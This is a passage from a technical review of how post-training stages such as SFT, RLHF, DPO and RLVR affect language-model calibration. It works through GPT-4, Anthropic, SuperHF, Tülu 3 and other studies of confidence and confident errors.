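The questions come from a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, A to D, and OpenAI drew a reliability diagram for each model, using the probability of each letter as the confidence in that option. The base model has an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model, labeled "ppo" in its plot, has an ECE of 0.074, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from less than one percentage point to more than seven. OpenAI concludes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly" and mentions the result while discussing how GPT-4 can be confidently wrong.

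The bins hold all four options for each question, including those the model rejects. If the ECE also covers all four, it understates overconfidence in the chosen answers. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 95%, splits the remaining 5% equally among the other three, and is right 80% of the time. It is overconfident in its chosen answers by 15 points. Each rejected option gets a probability of 1.7% but is right 6.7% of the time, a gap of 5 points. Three-quarters of the options are rejected, so the ECE over all four is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075, almost exactly the GPT-4 value.

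ECE can be calculated from every answer option or from the most likely option only, and OpenAI doesn't say which it used. Kadavath and colleagues include every option in their plots but calculate the ECE from the most likely option only. An ECE of 0.074 could therefore mean that GPT-4's chosen answers were overconfident by about 7 points, if only the most likely option was counted, or by about 15, if every option was. The base model scores 86.4% on the full MMLU, so if post-training left accuracy roughly unchanged, an overconfidence of 15 points would require near-certainty on almost every question. Even 7 points would be about half of the maximum possible at that accuracy.

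### Did accuracy change as well?

A drop in accuracy could also have caused the gap, and OpenAI doesn't report how many questions in the MMLU subset each version got right. The closest substitute is its comparison of the two versions on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including school, university admission and medical exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. This suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence but barely changed its knowledge.

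Scores on some exams changed more than the averages did. The score rose from 58.3% to 71.7% in AP Chemistry and fell from 90.0% to 76.7% in AP Microeconomics. Overall, 13 scores rose and 15 fell. The two AP exams have only 60 and 30 questions, so chance could explain changes of this size, and the lack of a consistent direction fits that explanation.

The exams are an imperfect stand-in for the MMLU subset, however, because the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter on the exams, while the plots use the probabilities of the letters themselves. A model could become less accurate when it answers directly but stay as accurate when it can reason first. OpenAI also found large improvements after RLHF on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so accuracy didn't stay the same on every test. The exam averages make a fall in knowledge an unlikely explanation for the calibration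 loss, but they can't show that accuracy on the plotted questions was constant.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI says it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, and the plot label identifies the algorithm as PPO. OpenAI gives no further details about the training method, data or model size, citing competition and safety. Stanford CRFM's transparency assessment, *OpenAI*, gave GPT-4 a score of 0 on disclosure of its training data licenses.

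A passage on safety in the technical report also mentions supervised fine-tuning data aimed at areas OpenAI wanted to improve, and rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 classifiers that reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The two plots therefore differ by at least three training signals: example responses, a reward learned from human preferences, and a reward based on written rules. OpenAI doesn't give their order or amounts, or the strength of any KL penalty. Despite the label "ppo", the difference between the plots is the effect of post-training as a whole.

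OpenAI also leaves out the number of questions, but the base model's ECE of 0.007 allows a rough estimate. If predictions are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance alone with 1,000 predictions, and about 0.01 with 10,000. The base model's ECE therefore suggests several thousand predictions or more, unless most of them lie near 0 or 1, where chance has less effect. Both plots use the same questions, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise in ECE.

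The format of the prompt is another unknown, and it can change how well calibrated even a base model looks. Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models became better calibrated when the prompt included a few worked questions. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because the models chose that option too rarely.

### Anthropic's repair with a single temperature

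Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied base models, but they also ran a "quick experiment" on models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. For a question with two options, this temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 and a confidence of 0.90 to 0.71. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same.

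Successful temperature scaling on one test would be weak evidence that a model's confidences still carried information about which answers were doubtful. If RLHF had erased this information and left the model 99% confident in every answer to a two-option test, it might still get 80% of the questions right. A temperature of 3.3 would then lower every confidence to 0.80 and bring the ECE to zero, but the confidences would still not separate right answers from wrong ones.

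Using the same temperature on three evaluations is a harder test. On a second set of questions where the imaginary model was right only 60% of the time, it would need a temperature of 11.3, so no single value could correct both sets. A temperature of 2.5 worked on all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF made the models' confidences more extreme but preserved most of the information in them. The correction was incomplete, as the theory of sharpening also predicts, because easy and hard questions need somewhat different temperatures.

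Kadavath and colleagues cite a similar pattern in earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models had bias scores close to those of a plain language model at a lower temperature. They attribute the miscalibration to reinforcement learning's tendency to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviors that receive the most reward. However, they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct, for example by disturbing the ranking of confidences. Their experiment covers one training recipe, and GPT-4 may have gone through much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI published no temperature-corrected version of its own plot, so it is unknown whether changing the temperature would also have corrected GPT-4's calibration.

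### RLHF from two starting points

*SuperHF* gives a more detailed comparison because it applies the same training to two versions of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. One is the base model. The other, called Instruct, is the base model after supervised fine-tuning on about 12,000 examples of instructions and responses. The paper trains both versions with PPO-based RLHF and with its own method, also called SuperHF. In this method, the language model writes a batch of responses, for example 16, and a reward model picks the best one. The language model then trains on that response with the ordinary token-prediction loss and a KL penalty, and the cycle repeats.

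The calibration test again uses MMLU and the probabilities of the four answer letters. It measures miscalibration as the mean squared distance between the plotted bars and the diagonal, which isn't comparable with ECE.

| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B, base | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

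RLHF made calibration worse only when it started from Instruct, and the effect was small. The typical distance from the diagonal, calculated by taking square roots, rose from 9.0 to 10.1 points. RLHF reduced the error when it started from the base model, but this is weak evidence in its favor because that run did not significantly raise the reward it was supposed to maximize. The run from Instruct, which worsened calibration, raised the reward by much more.

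Another sign of sharpening is that the RLHF model gave some options a probability above 0.9, which LLaMA-7B, the base model, never did. The base model's plot therefore has no bar in the top bin, and neither does the plot after SuperHF training from the base model. The RLHF model's overall error still fell.

*SuperHF* suggests that its method improves calibration because a supervised loss rewards accurate probabilities, which PPO is not guaranteed to do. This can be only part of the explanation, because the loss fits the model to responses that a reward model has selected, and that selection favors some answers over others.

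The direction of the KL penalty is another possible cause. Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the new model moves towards certainty in the first. The RLHF penalty averages over the new model's own output, and before multiplication by $\beta$ it never exceeds $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.36. The SuperHF penalty averages over the reference model's output. It is 1.46 when the first answer's probability reaches 0.999, and it grows without limit as the second answer's probability approaches zero. SuperHF therefore penalizes near-certainty much more heavily, whatever loss is used for the rest of the training.

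The RLHF runs may also have been poor examples of the method. During the search for good settings, 37% of them diverged. Both finished RLHF models also did badly when GPT-4 compared the models' responses, which the researchers took as a sign that training had gone too far. A better-tuned PPO run might have come closer to SuperHF, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general is worse for calibration than supervised training on selected responses.

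### Llama 2 and paraphrased questions

The letter probabilities in these studies come from one wording of each question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined how much the wording matters by comparing the base and chat versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used the first 1,000 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question, using either a single wording or several paraphrases, and measured how widely the answers varied in meaning, treating wide variation as low confidence.

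Cox and colleagues call their measure calibration, but it is AUROC, so it concerns ranking only. The table gives it as a percentage.

| Questions and sampling | Base | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, one wording, 12 answers | 87.5 | 79.2 |
| TriviaQA, six wordings, 2 answers each | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| Natural Questions, one wording, 12 answers | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| Natural Questions, six wordings, 2 answers each | 77.9 | 73.1 |

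With a single wording, the chat model is 8 to 10 points worse than the base model. Spreading the same number of samples over six wordings closes about half the gap and hardly changes the base model's results. Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to the exact wording of a question, and they suggest that post-training overfits it to particular phrasings. The base model is also sensitive to wording. When the samples came from two paraphrases of a TriviaQA question, differences between the paraphrases accounted for 34% of the variation in the base model's answers and 38% in the chat model's. If wording had no effect, the figure would be about 17%.

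The lower AUROC can be consistent with Anthropic's result, because sharpening can lower AUROC when confidence comes from only 12 samples, even if the model has kept the information it needs to rank doubtful answers correctly. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.9. All 12 samples agree about 1% of the time for the first and 28% of the time for the second, so sampling separates the two fairly well. If sharpening raises these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.999, all 12 samples agree 89% and 99% of the time, and the two answers usually look equally certain even though their probabilities still differ. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the answers of both models further.

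Paraphrasing would help in that situation because a sharpened model may give one answer almost every time to one wording and a different answer almost every time to another. Sampling across several wordings would then reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling from a single wording misses. The study thus shows that the chat model's uncertainty is harder to recover by sampling, but it does not show how much of that uncertainty post-training destroyed. It also cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, since Llama 2's chat version went through supervised fine-tuning as well.

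### Exaggeration or sharpening

The GPT-4 result has two common explanations. The first is that people who compare answers prefer a confident tone, the reward model learns this preference, and the language model learns to exaggerate its confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), for example, proposes calibrating the reward used in RLHF. The second is that sharpening alone can make a model overconfident, even if people don't prefer confident answers.

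The exaggeration account fits stated confidence and tone better than it fits the GPT-4 plots. Raters see text, not token probabilities, and an answer of just "B" has no tone to reward. To explain the plots, a habit of confident wording would have to carry over to the probabilities of single letters. Sharpening acts on probabilities directly, but it also has to carry over between kinds of task. In *SuperHF*, for example, the training prompts were mainly users' questions and instructions, yet the letter probabilities on MMLU changed.

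Anthropic's repair of calibration with a single temperature favors sharpening, but not decisively. One temperature could also have corrected the probabilities if raters' preference for confidence had inflated them all in a similar way. Training with a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right would help distinguish the two explanations. Raters' preferences don't affect that reward, so overconfident letter probabilities after such training would have to come from sharpening or some other cause.

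The answer format could also account for some of the loss. Base models often continue a list of options with a letter, while a chat model may be more likely to begin with a phrase such as "The correct answer is". The probabilities of the bare letters then describe a reply that the chat model would rarely give. *SuperHF* rescales the four letter probabilities to sum to 1, which removes the probability of other openings, but the remaining proportions may not match the model's usual choices. OpenAI doesn't say whether it rescaled the probabilities or how it prompted the post-trained model.

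### Several stages between two curves

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version can show that calibration changed on a given test and by how much. For GPT-4, the change is large and unlikely to be noise. But the comparison doesn't show which training stage caused it. Supervised fine-tuning could have caused all of the calibration loss before PPO began, PPO could have caused all of it, or one stage could have worsened calibration and another partly restored it.

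In *SuperHF*, supervised fine-tuning lowered LLaMA-7B's calibration error from 0.0212 to 0.0081, and RLHF then raised it to 0.0102. Comparing only the first and last models would show the error halving and wrongly suggest that RLHF improved calibration. GPT-4's two plots could be misleading in the same way.

Two curves also don't show how calibration changed within a stage. It might decline steadily, or it might improve at first and collapse near the end, in which case stopping earlier would avoid the loss. Testing these possibilities requires checkpoints from during the training run, or separate models that share a base and differ in one training method. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) takes the second approach, with separate MMLU reliability diagrams for versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

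## Open models measured stage by stage

With open models, researchers can separate the training stages that the GPT-4 plots combine, either by testing checkpoints that developers release after each stage or by running the stages themselves. In the studies below, DPO makes models clearly more overconfident, while findings on supervised fine-tuning are mixed. Only one of the studies measures RLVR separately.

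### Instruction tuning and RLHF on LLaMA-7B

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, ran the post-training stages themselves on LLaMA-7B. They began with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. For this they used Alpaca, which has 52,000 pairs that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant, which has about 11,000 pairs that volunteers wrote. They compared the two data sets at equal size and trained for three epochs (passes over the data).

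Confidence was measured from token probabilities on three tasks: predicting a token in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and choosing an answer letter on MMLU. Instruction tuning generally raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on all three, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on OpenAssistant, and the harm usually grew with each epoch. On MMLU, the first epoch of OpenAssistant improved calibration, but later epochs quickly made it worse.

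Overfitting to a small data set would produce this pattern. LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, nearly stopped the decline, and the ECE often changed by only about 0.001 during training. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that calibration generally improved with more pre-training on a large and varied body of text. They suspect that Alpaca harms calibration more than OpenAssistant does because its responses are more alike. That is plausible, but the two data sets also differ in style and in who wrote them.

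Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to a model they had already tuned on Alpaca, using PPO for three epochs, and its ECE did not change significantly. However, the run may have changed the model very little, because they trained with LoRA, which had also limited the damage in instruction tuning, and they don't report how much the reward rose. The feedback came from GPT-4 rankings, not from people. All the post-training results come from one base model of one size.

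### Agreement confidence after fine-tuning and DPO

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They used agreement confidence, which is less sensitive to phrasing than token probabilities. They put five worked examples in each prompt, sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning.

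The base model was well calibrated and the fine-tuned version stayed fairly close to it, but the DPO version was much worse. This is the order we would expect from the training losses, but the comparison covers only one sequence of models. Nakkiran and colleagues summarize their results as showing that reinforcement learning breaks calibration, although DPO involves no reinforcement learning and this comparison includes neither RLHF nor RLVR.

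Their larger survey covers more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The post-trained models went through different mixtures of training stages, so the survey can't show which stage caused the miscalibration.

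It is unclear why supervised fine-tuning did so little harm to calibration here and more in the LLaMA-7B experiments. The two studies used different data and measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models usually stop pre-training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise, whereas developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often train past that point, which makes the classifier overconfident. Training for three epochs on a small instruction data set may resemble the classifier case.

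### Miscalibration without any reward

Base models are not always calibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues asked base models to reason step by step on two sets of mathematics problems, the models became underconfident. The same models were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics was not the cause. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the sampled answers.

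After post-training, models that reasoned step by step were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, a set of mostly competition-level problems. Sharpening could produce both results. For example, training might raise the share of samples that give the most common answer from 70% to 85%. If that answer is right 98% of the time, as it might be on easy problems, underconfidence would shrink from 28 points to 13. If it is right only 50% of the time, overconfidence would grow from 20 points to 35.

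A fair test of post-training therefore has to let both the base model and the trained model reason before answering, or neither. If only the trained model reasons, the reasoning alone may have caused a change that looks like an effect of training.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) is the most detailed study of separate stages. The researchers first compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 9,758 came from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The models gave their most likely answer to each question, and the researchers used the geometric mean of its token probabilities as the confidence. They focused on wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, called confident errors below.

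Post-training multiplied these errors by 10 to 35. The table also shows how many of the answers above the threshold were wrong, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base and post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
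| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The headline 10- to 35-fold increase in confident wrong answers combines two changes. After post-training, Qwen3-8B gave 3.6 times as many confident answers, and each was 9.9 times as likely to be wrong, so it gave about 35 times as many confident wrong answers. The rise in the share that are wrong is the better sign of miscalibration, because more confident answers would be welcome if they were right.

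Even that share needs careful interpretation, because an answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.95 can have a lower probability as a whole. A three-token answer meets the threshold with a total probability of only 0.95³, or 0.86. If every confident answer had that probability, a calibrated model would get 14% of them wrong. Most are probably above 0.86, so the expected error rate is lower, but a share of 11% is much weaker evidence of overconfidence than one of 25%.

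Faulty grading doesn't explain the result, because two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed 493 as factually wrong. The errors were also stable. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, the post-trained models repeated the same wrong answer for 68% of the questions.

This stability makes agreement confidence a poor filter. Among answers above the threshold, agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, close to guessing. Sharpening can have this effect when confidence comes from only a few samples, as in the Llama 2 comparison. Token probabilities did better, at 0.66 and 0.72, so they still carried some information about which answers were wrong, even within this narrow range. Applying temperature scaling to them might have lowered the inflated confidences. The method had largely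 restored calibration in Anthropic's RLHF models, but Huang and colleagues did not try it as a correction.

They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Mistral-7B, using 4,000 confident answers, half of them right and half wrong. Near the last layer, the classifiers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.81 in the model they label as base and 0.80 after ten epochs of DPO, so the training barely reduced the information about correctness inside the model. The classifiers learned from labeled answers, though, so this doesn't mean that the model itself used the information.

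### The effect of the chat format

Post-trained models usually receive questions inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. The template could raise confidence by itself, so Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models only the question, without the template.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare question |
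| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. The share of the original increase in confident errors that remained was 51% for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. These figures don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

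The chat template matters when comparing a base model's confidence with a chat model's. It is not a separate cause in the usual sense, because a model learns to respond to it during post-training.

The test also prompted the base and post-trained models differently, although Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base model's. The base models received two worked examples and an instruction to answer with only a name, while the post-trained models in the bare condition received neither. Worked examples improved calibration in Anthropic's base models, so leaving them out may have led the post-trained models to make more confident errors. A cleaner test would have given both versions of each model the same prompt, including the examples.

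### The Tülu 3 sequence

Huang and colleagues then studied Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that starts from Llama-3.1-8B and applies SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. They tested four checkpoints, the base model and the model after each stage, on the same 22,267 questions.

| Checkpoint | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
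| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 6.5% | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors rose by 789 in total. SFT added 195 (25%), DPO 363 (46%) and RLVR 231 (29%), so about 70% of the increase came before the model received any binary correctness reward.

RLVR added few confident answers overall, but about 24% of the net increase consisted of wrong answers, compared with 17% for DPO and 12% for SFT. This may be because RLVR came last, which is a simpler explanation than RLVR being especially harmful. If every stage sharpens the model's probabilities without changing their order, the answers most likely to be right cross the 0.95 threshold first, and the last stage adds those most likely to be wrong.

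The rise after SFT conflicts with the finding that agreement confidence survives fine-tuning fairly well. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss, which pushes the probability of each observed token towards 1. But pre-training uses the same loss, also on single observed tokens, and the base model it produced had the fewest errors in the sequence. The data are a more likely cause. *OLMo-Detect* describes a later version of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data, in which developers sampled five solutions to each of certain synthetic mathematics questions and kept only the questions on which a majority agreed. Such a filter removes questions on which the generating model was uncertain, so the data reflect less uncertainty than the task warrants. Fine-tuning may also have made the model's short answers more uniform in wording, which raises token probabilities without making the model more certain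 of the fact.

Huang and colleagues don't say which tasks the RLVR stage used. The Tülu 3 recipe appears to have used mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of words, but no trivia. If so, the model was never rewarded for answering questions like those in the test, and the rise from 621 to 852 is a side effect of training on other tasks. The simple account of sharpening doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the tested questions are rewarded. The result also leaves open how RLVR would affect calibration on mathematics, where the reward applies directly and accuracy should improve.

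*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) gives separate evidence that RLVR sharpens this family of models on mathematics. It tested Tülu 3.1, a later version of the recipe, on competition problems. The model after RLVR was more likely than the DPO model to find a right answer at least once in 16 attempts, but the DPO model was more likely to find one in 256. RLVR had concentrated probability on fewer solutions, which helps when attempts are few but hurts when there are many. The experiment measured variety rather than calibration, but a loss of variety also raises agreement confidence.

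### The Zephyr sequence and answer length

In the same analysis of Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. Taken at face value, the drop means that SFT nearly eliminated confident errors.

Answer length explains most of the fall. The base model's answers averaged about 3 tokens, while the SFT model wrote sentences of 10 to 12 tokens. Words like "the" and "official" have many alternatives, so they pull the geometric mean below 0.95 even if the model gives the name a probability close to 1. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, compared with 1,341 for the base model.

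The DPO model's answers were longer still, at about 29 tokens when right and 41 when wrong, so its 655 errors aren't comparable with the earlier counts either. About half of its answers reached the length limit. Doubling the limit hardly changed the rate of confident errors, but all the other words in an answer still affect the average.

To avoid the problem of length, Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy, or spread, of the first token's probabilities. It fell from 3.15 in the base model to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. They treat this as a measure of certainty about the answer, but when a model writes full sentences, the first token is often just "The", and low entropy there doesn't show certainty about the subject. The measure works better for Tülu 3, whose answers averaged about three tokens and so usually began with the name. Its first-token entropy fell from 3.63 to 2.82,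 2.15 and 1.94 over the three stages.

Agreement confidence avoids most of these difficulties, so the Mistral-7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues is better evidence than the Zephyr counts that DPO harms calibration, even though the models were similar.

### A cap on the DPO margin

Huang and colleagues propose that DPO causes confident errors because its loss always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. To test this, they capped the gap. Let $\Delta$ be the amount that training has added to the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Their loss for a pair is

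$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M)\bigr), \qquad M = 3.8\, e^{-H/\ln |V|},$$

where $H$ is the starting model's entropy at the first token and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches $M$, the loss is flat and the pair stops pushing the model. The cap is lower when the starting model is uncertain, though not by much. At an entropy of 0.9, about the starting model's average on the test questions, $M$ is 3.5 instead of 3.8.

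The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B was trained on 3,000 preference pairs with both losses. It made 1,615 confident errors before this training, so the experiment concerns further damage to a model that was already overconfident.

| Epochs of training | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, capped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
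| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The cap reduced confident errors by 2% after one epoch and by 35% after eight. This supports the mechanism for long training, where margins have time to grow. It provides little evidence about training for one epoch, in which the standard loss added only 15 errors.

The cap looks less effective when measured by ECE, which after ten epochs was 0.410 with standard DPO and 0.363 with the cap. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 0.84 in both cases. On that assumption, the cap lowered ECE by preserving accuracy and left average confidence just as high. It still kept more of the wrong answers below 0.95 confidence.

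A weaker KL penalty led to more confident errors, as the theory of sharpening predicts. After one epoch of standard DPO, there were 1,701 confident errors with $\beta = 0.05$ and 1,595 with $\beta = 0.2$. This difference is small compared with the increases of tenfold or more between base and released models.

The mechanism also did not appear when Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO. Its margin did not grow unchecked, and the capped version produced slightly more confident errors than the standard one. Yet the released Qwen3-8B showed the largest increase over its base model of all five pairs, and this experiment did not reproduce whatever caused it.

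### Conflicting figures in the preprint

The counts in *The Alignment Paradox* need independent confirmation because some of the paper's results contradict each other. In the main comparison, post-training lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%. But in the breakdown by question set, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA, or from about 36% to 48% on the two sets combined. Results for the other models that appear in both the comparison and the breakdown conflict in the same way.

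The ECE values also conflict. The main comparison gives the Mistral-7B base model an ECE of 0.097 on all questions, while the breakdown gives 0.045 on PopQA and 0.036 on TriviaQA. With the same answers and bins, the combined ECE can't exceed the larger of the two dataset values, because pooling the questions can cancel gaps between confidence and accuracy but can't enlarge them. The figures must come from different runs, or one set contains errors.

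If accuracy fell by 11 points, that drop could account for up to 11 of the 28 points by which Mistral-7B's ECE rose. If accuracy rose instead, higher confidence would have to account for more than the full 28 points.

The number of confident errors also varies between tests. Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for Tülu 3, has 38 in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in the stage-by-stage test. But every comparison of a base model with its released version shows a large increase in confident errors, so the direction of the change is more credible than any particular factor of increase.

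### Why the stages can't share the blame neatly

The shares of 25%, 46% and 29% for Tülu 3 hold only if the change is measured by the number of errors. Other reasonable measures from the same test divide it differently.

| Measure of the change in Tülu 3 | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of confident errors | 25% | 46% | 29% |
| Logarithm of that number | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Share of confident answers that were wrong | 42% | 38% | 20% |
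| Fall in first-token entropy | 48% | 40% | 13% |

DPO did the most damage by the first measure and SFT by the other three. The logarithm compares the factors by which each stage multiplied confident errors, which were 4.1 for SFT, 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR. It is also sensitive to the base model's error count, which is uncertain. If the base model had made 23 confident errors instead of 63, SFT would have multiplied them by 11, but its share of the added errors would have risen only from 25% to 28%.

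Counting confident errors with a threshold can also attribute an error to one stage when several contributed equally. Suppose a wrong answer starts with log-odds of 1, a probability of 0.73, and each of three stages adds 1 to the log-odds. The probability rises to 0.88, then 0.95, then 0.98. If the answer crosses the threshold at the second stage, the count attributes the error to that stage alone. If the stages were reordered, the error would be attributed to whichever stage was now second.

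A stage's effect can also depend on the stages before it. DPO starts from the answers and habits that SFT created, and RLVR starts from a distribution that DPO has narrowed. A model that rarely produces a second answer leaves reinforcement learning few different answers to compare, so RLVR might sharpen a base model much more than it sharpened Tülu 3. It might also sharpen a base model less, if DPO made Tülu 3 easier to change. The increase from 621 to 852 is the effect of RLVR after SFT and DPO, with Tülu 3's data and amount of training, so it can't be applied to runs that use RLVR alone.

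Models with other training sequences could help separate these effects. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists several with public checkpoints. Apertus 1.5 8B goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, the reverse of Tülu 3's order. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has two fine-tuned versions that researchers could compare with RL-Zero, which skips fine-tuning. OLMo 2 follows the Tülu 3 recipe in the same order, so testing it could show whether the Tülu 3 result holds for another base model, but not whether the order matters.

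## Stated confidence after RLHF

The measurements so far concern the probabilities that models assign to their answers, not the confidence they state. Studies from 2023 seem to disagree about whether stated confidence is reliable.

### Stated confidence against sampled answers

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five RLHF models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

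The researchers estimated the answer probabilities in this comparison by sampling ten answers to each question and counting how many agreed, so the baseline was agreement confidence, not token probability. With only ten samples, noise alone raises the ECE. For example, if a calibrated model gives its most common answer with probability 0.7 on every question in a set, and is right 70% of the time, that answer's share of the ten samples will usually be between 0.5 and 0.9. Accuracy is 70% whatever the share, so the ECE is about 0.11. Sampling noise is smaller in a model that gives nearly the same answer every time, as RLHF models often do, so the noise probably explains only part of the gap.

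Part of the improvement came from the prompt. For the two GPT models on SciQ and TruthfulQA, most of the gain came from asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, instead of a single answer. A model that would write 95% after a single answer may write 70% once it has listed three alternatives. The comparison can't show whether RLHF improved or damaged stated confidence, because it didn't include the same models before RLHF.

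### High numbers whatever the accuracy

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and the open chat model Vicuna 13B. The tasks included school mathematics, counting objects, professional law and business ethics. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence, the models mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. On the GSM8K word problems, accuracy in each confidence bin was much lower than the stated confidence.

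They suggest that the models imitate how people talk about confidence. If so, the habit comes at least partly from pre-training text. That would fit with *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, which reports that three base models favored a few high values before any reinforcement learning.

Models can state high confidence and still produce the halved ECE that Tian and colleagues found. Suppose a model writes 90% after every answer and repeats the same answer in 99% of its samples. On a trivia test where it is right 80% of the time, the ECE is 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.19 for agreement between samples, so stated confidence cuts the error by nearly half. On mathematics problems where it is right 40% of the time, the errors are 0.50 and 0.59, so stated confidence is still better but badly overconfident. Because it is the same for every answer, stated confidence ranks right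 answers above wrong ones no better than chance on either test.

Xiong and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce the ECE considerably, but ranking right answers above wrong ones remained harder. With one of their prompts, the model states its confidence in each reasoning step, and the product is its overall confidence, so five steps at 95% give 77%. Multiplying lowers the confidence even when every step is right, which helps an overconfident model's ECE but does not necessarily improve its ranking.

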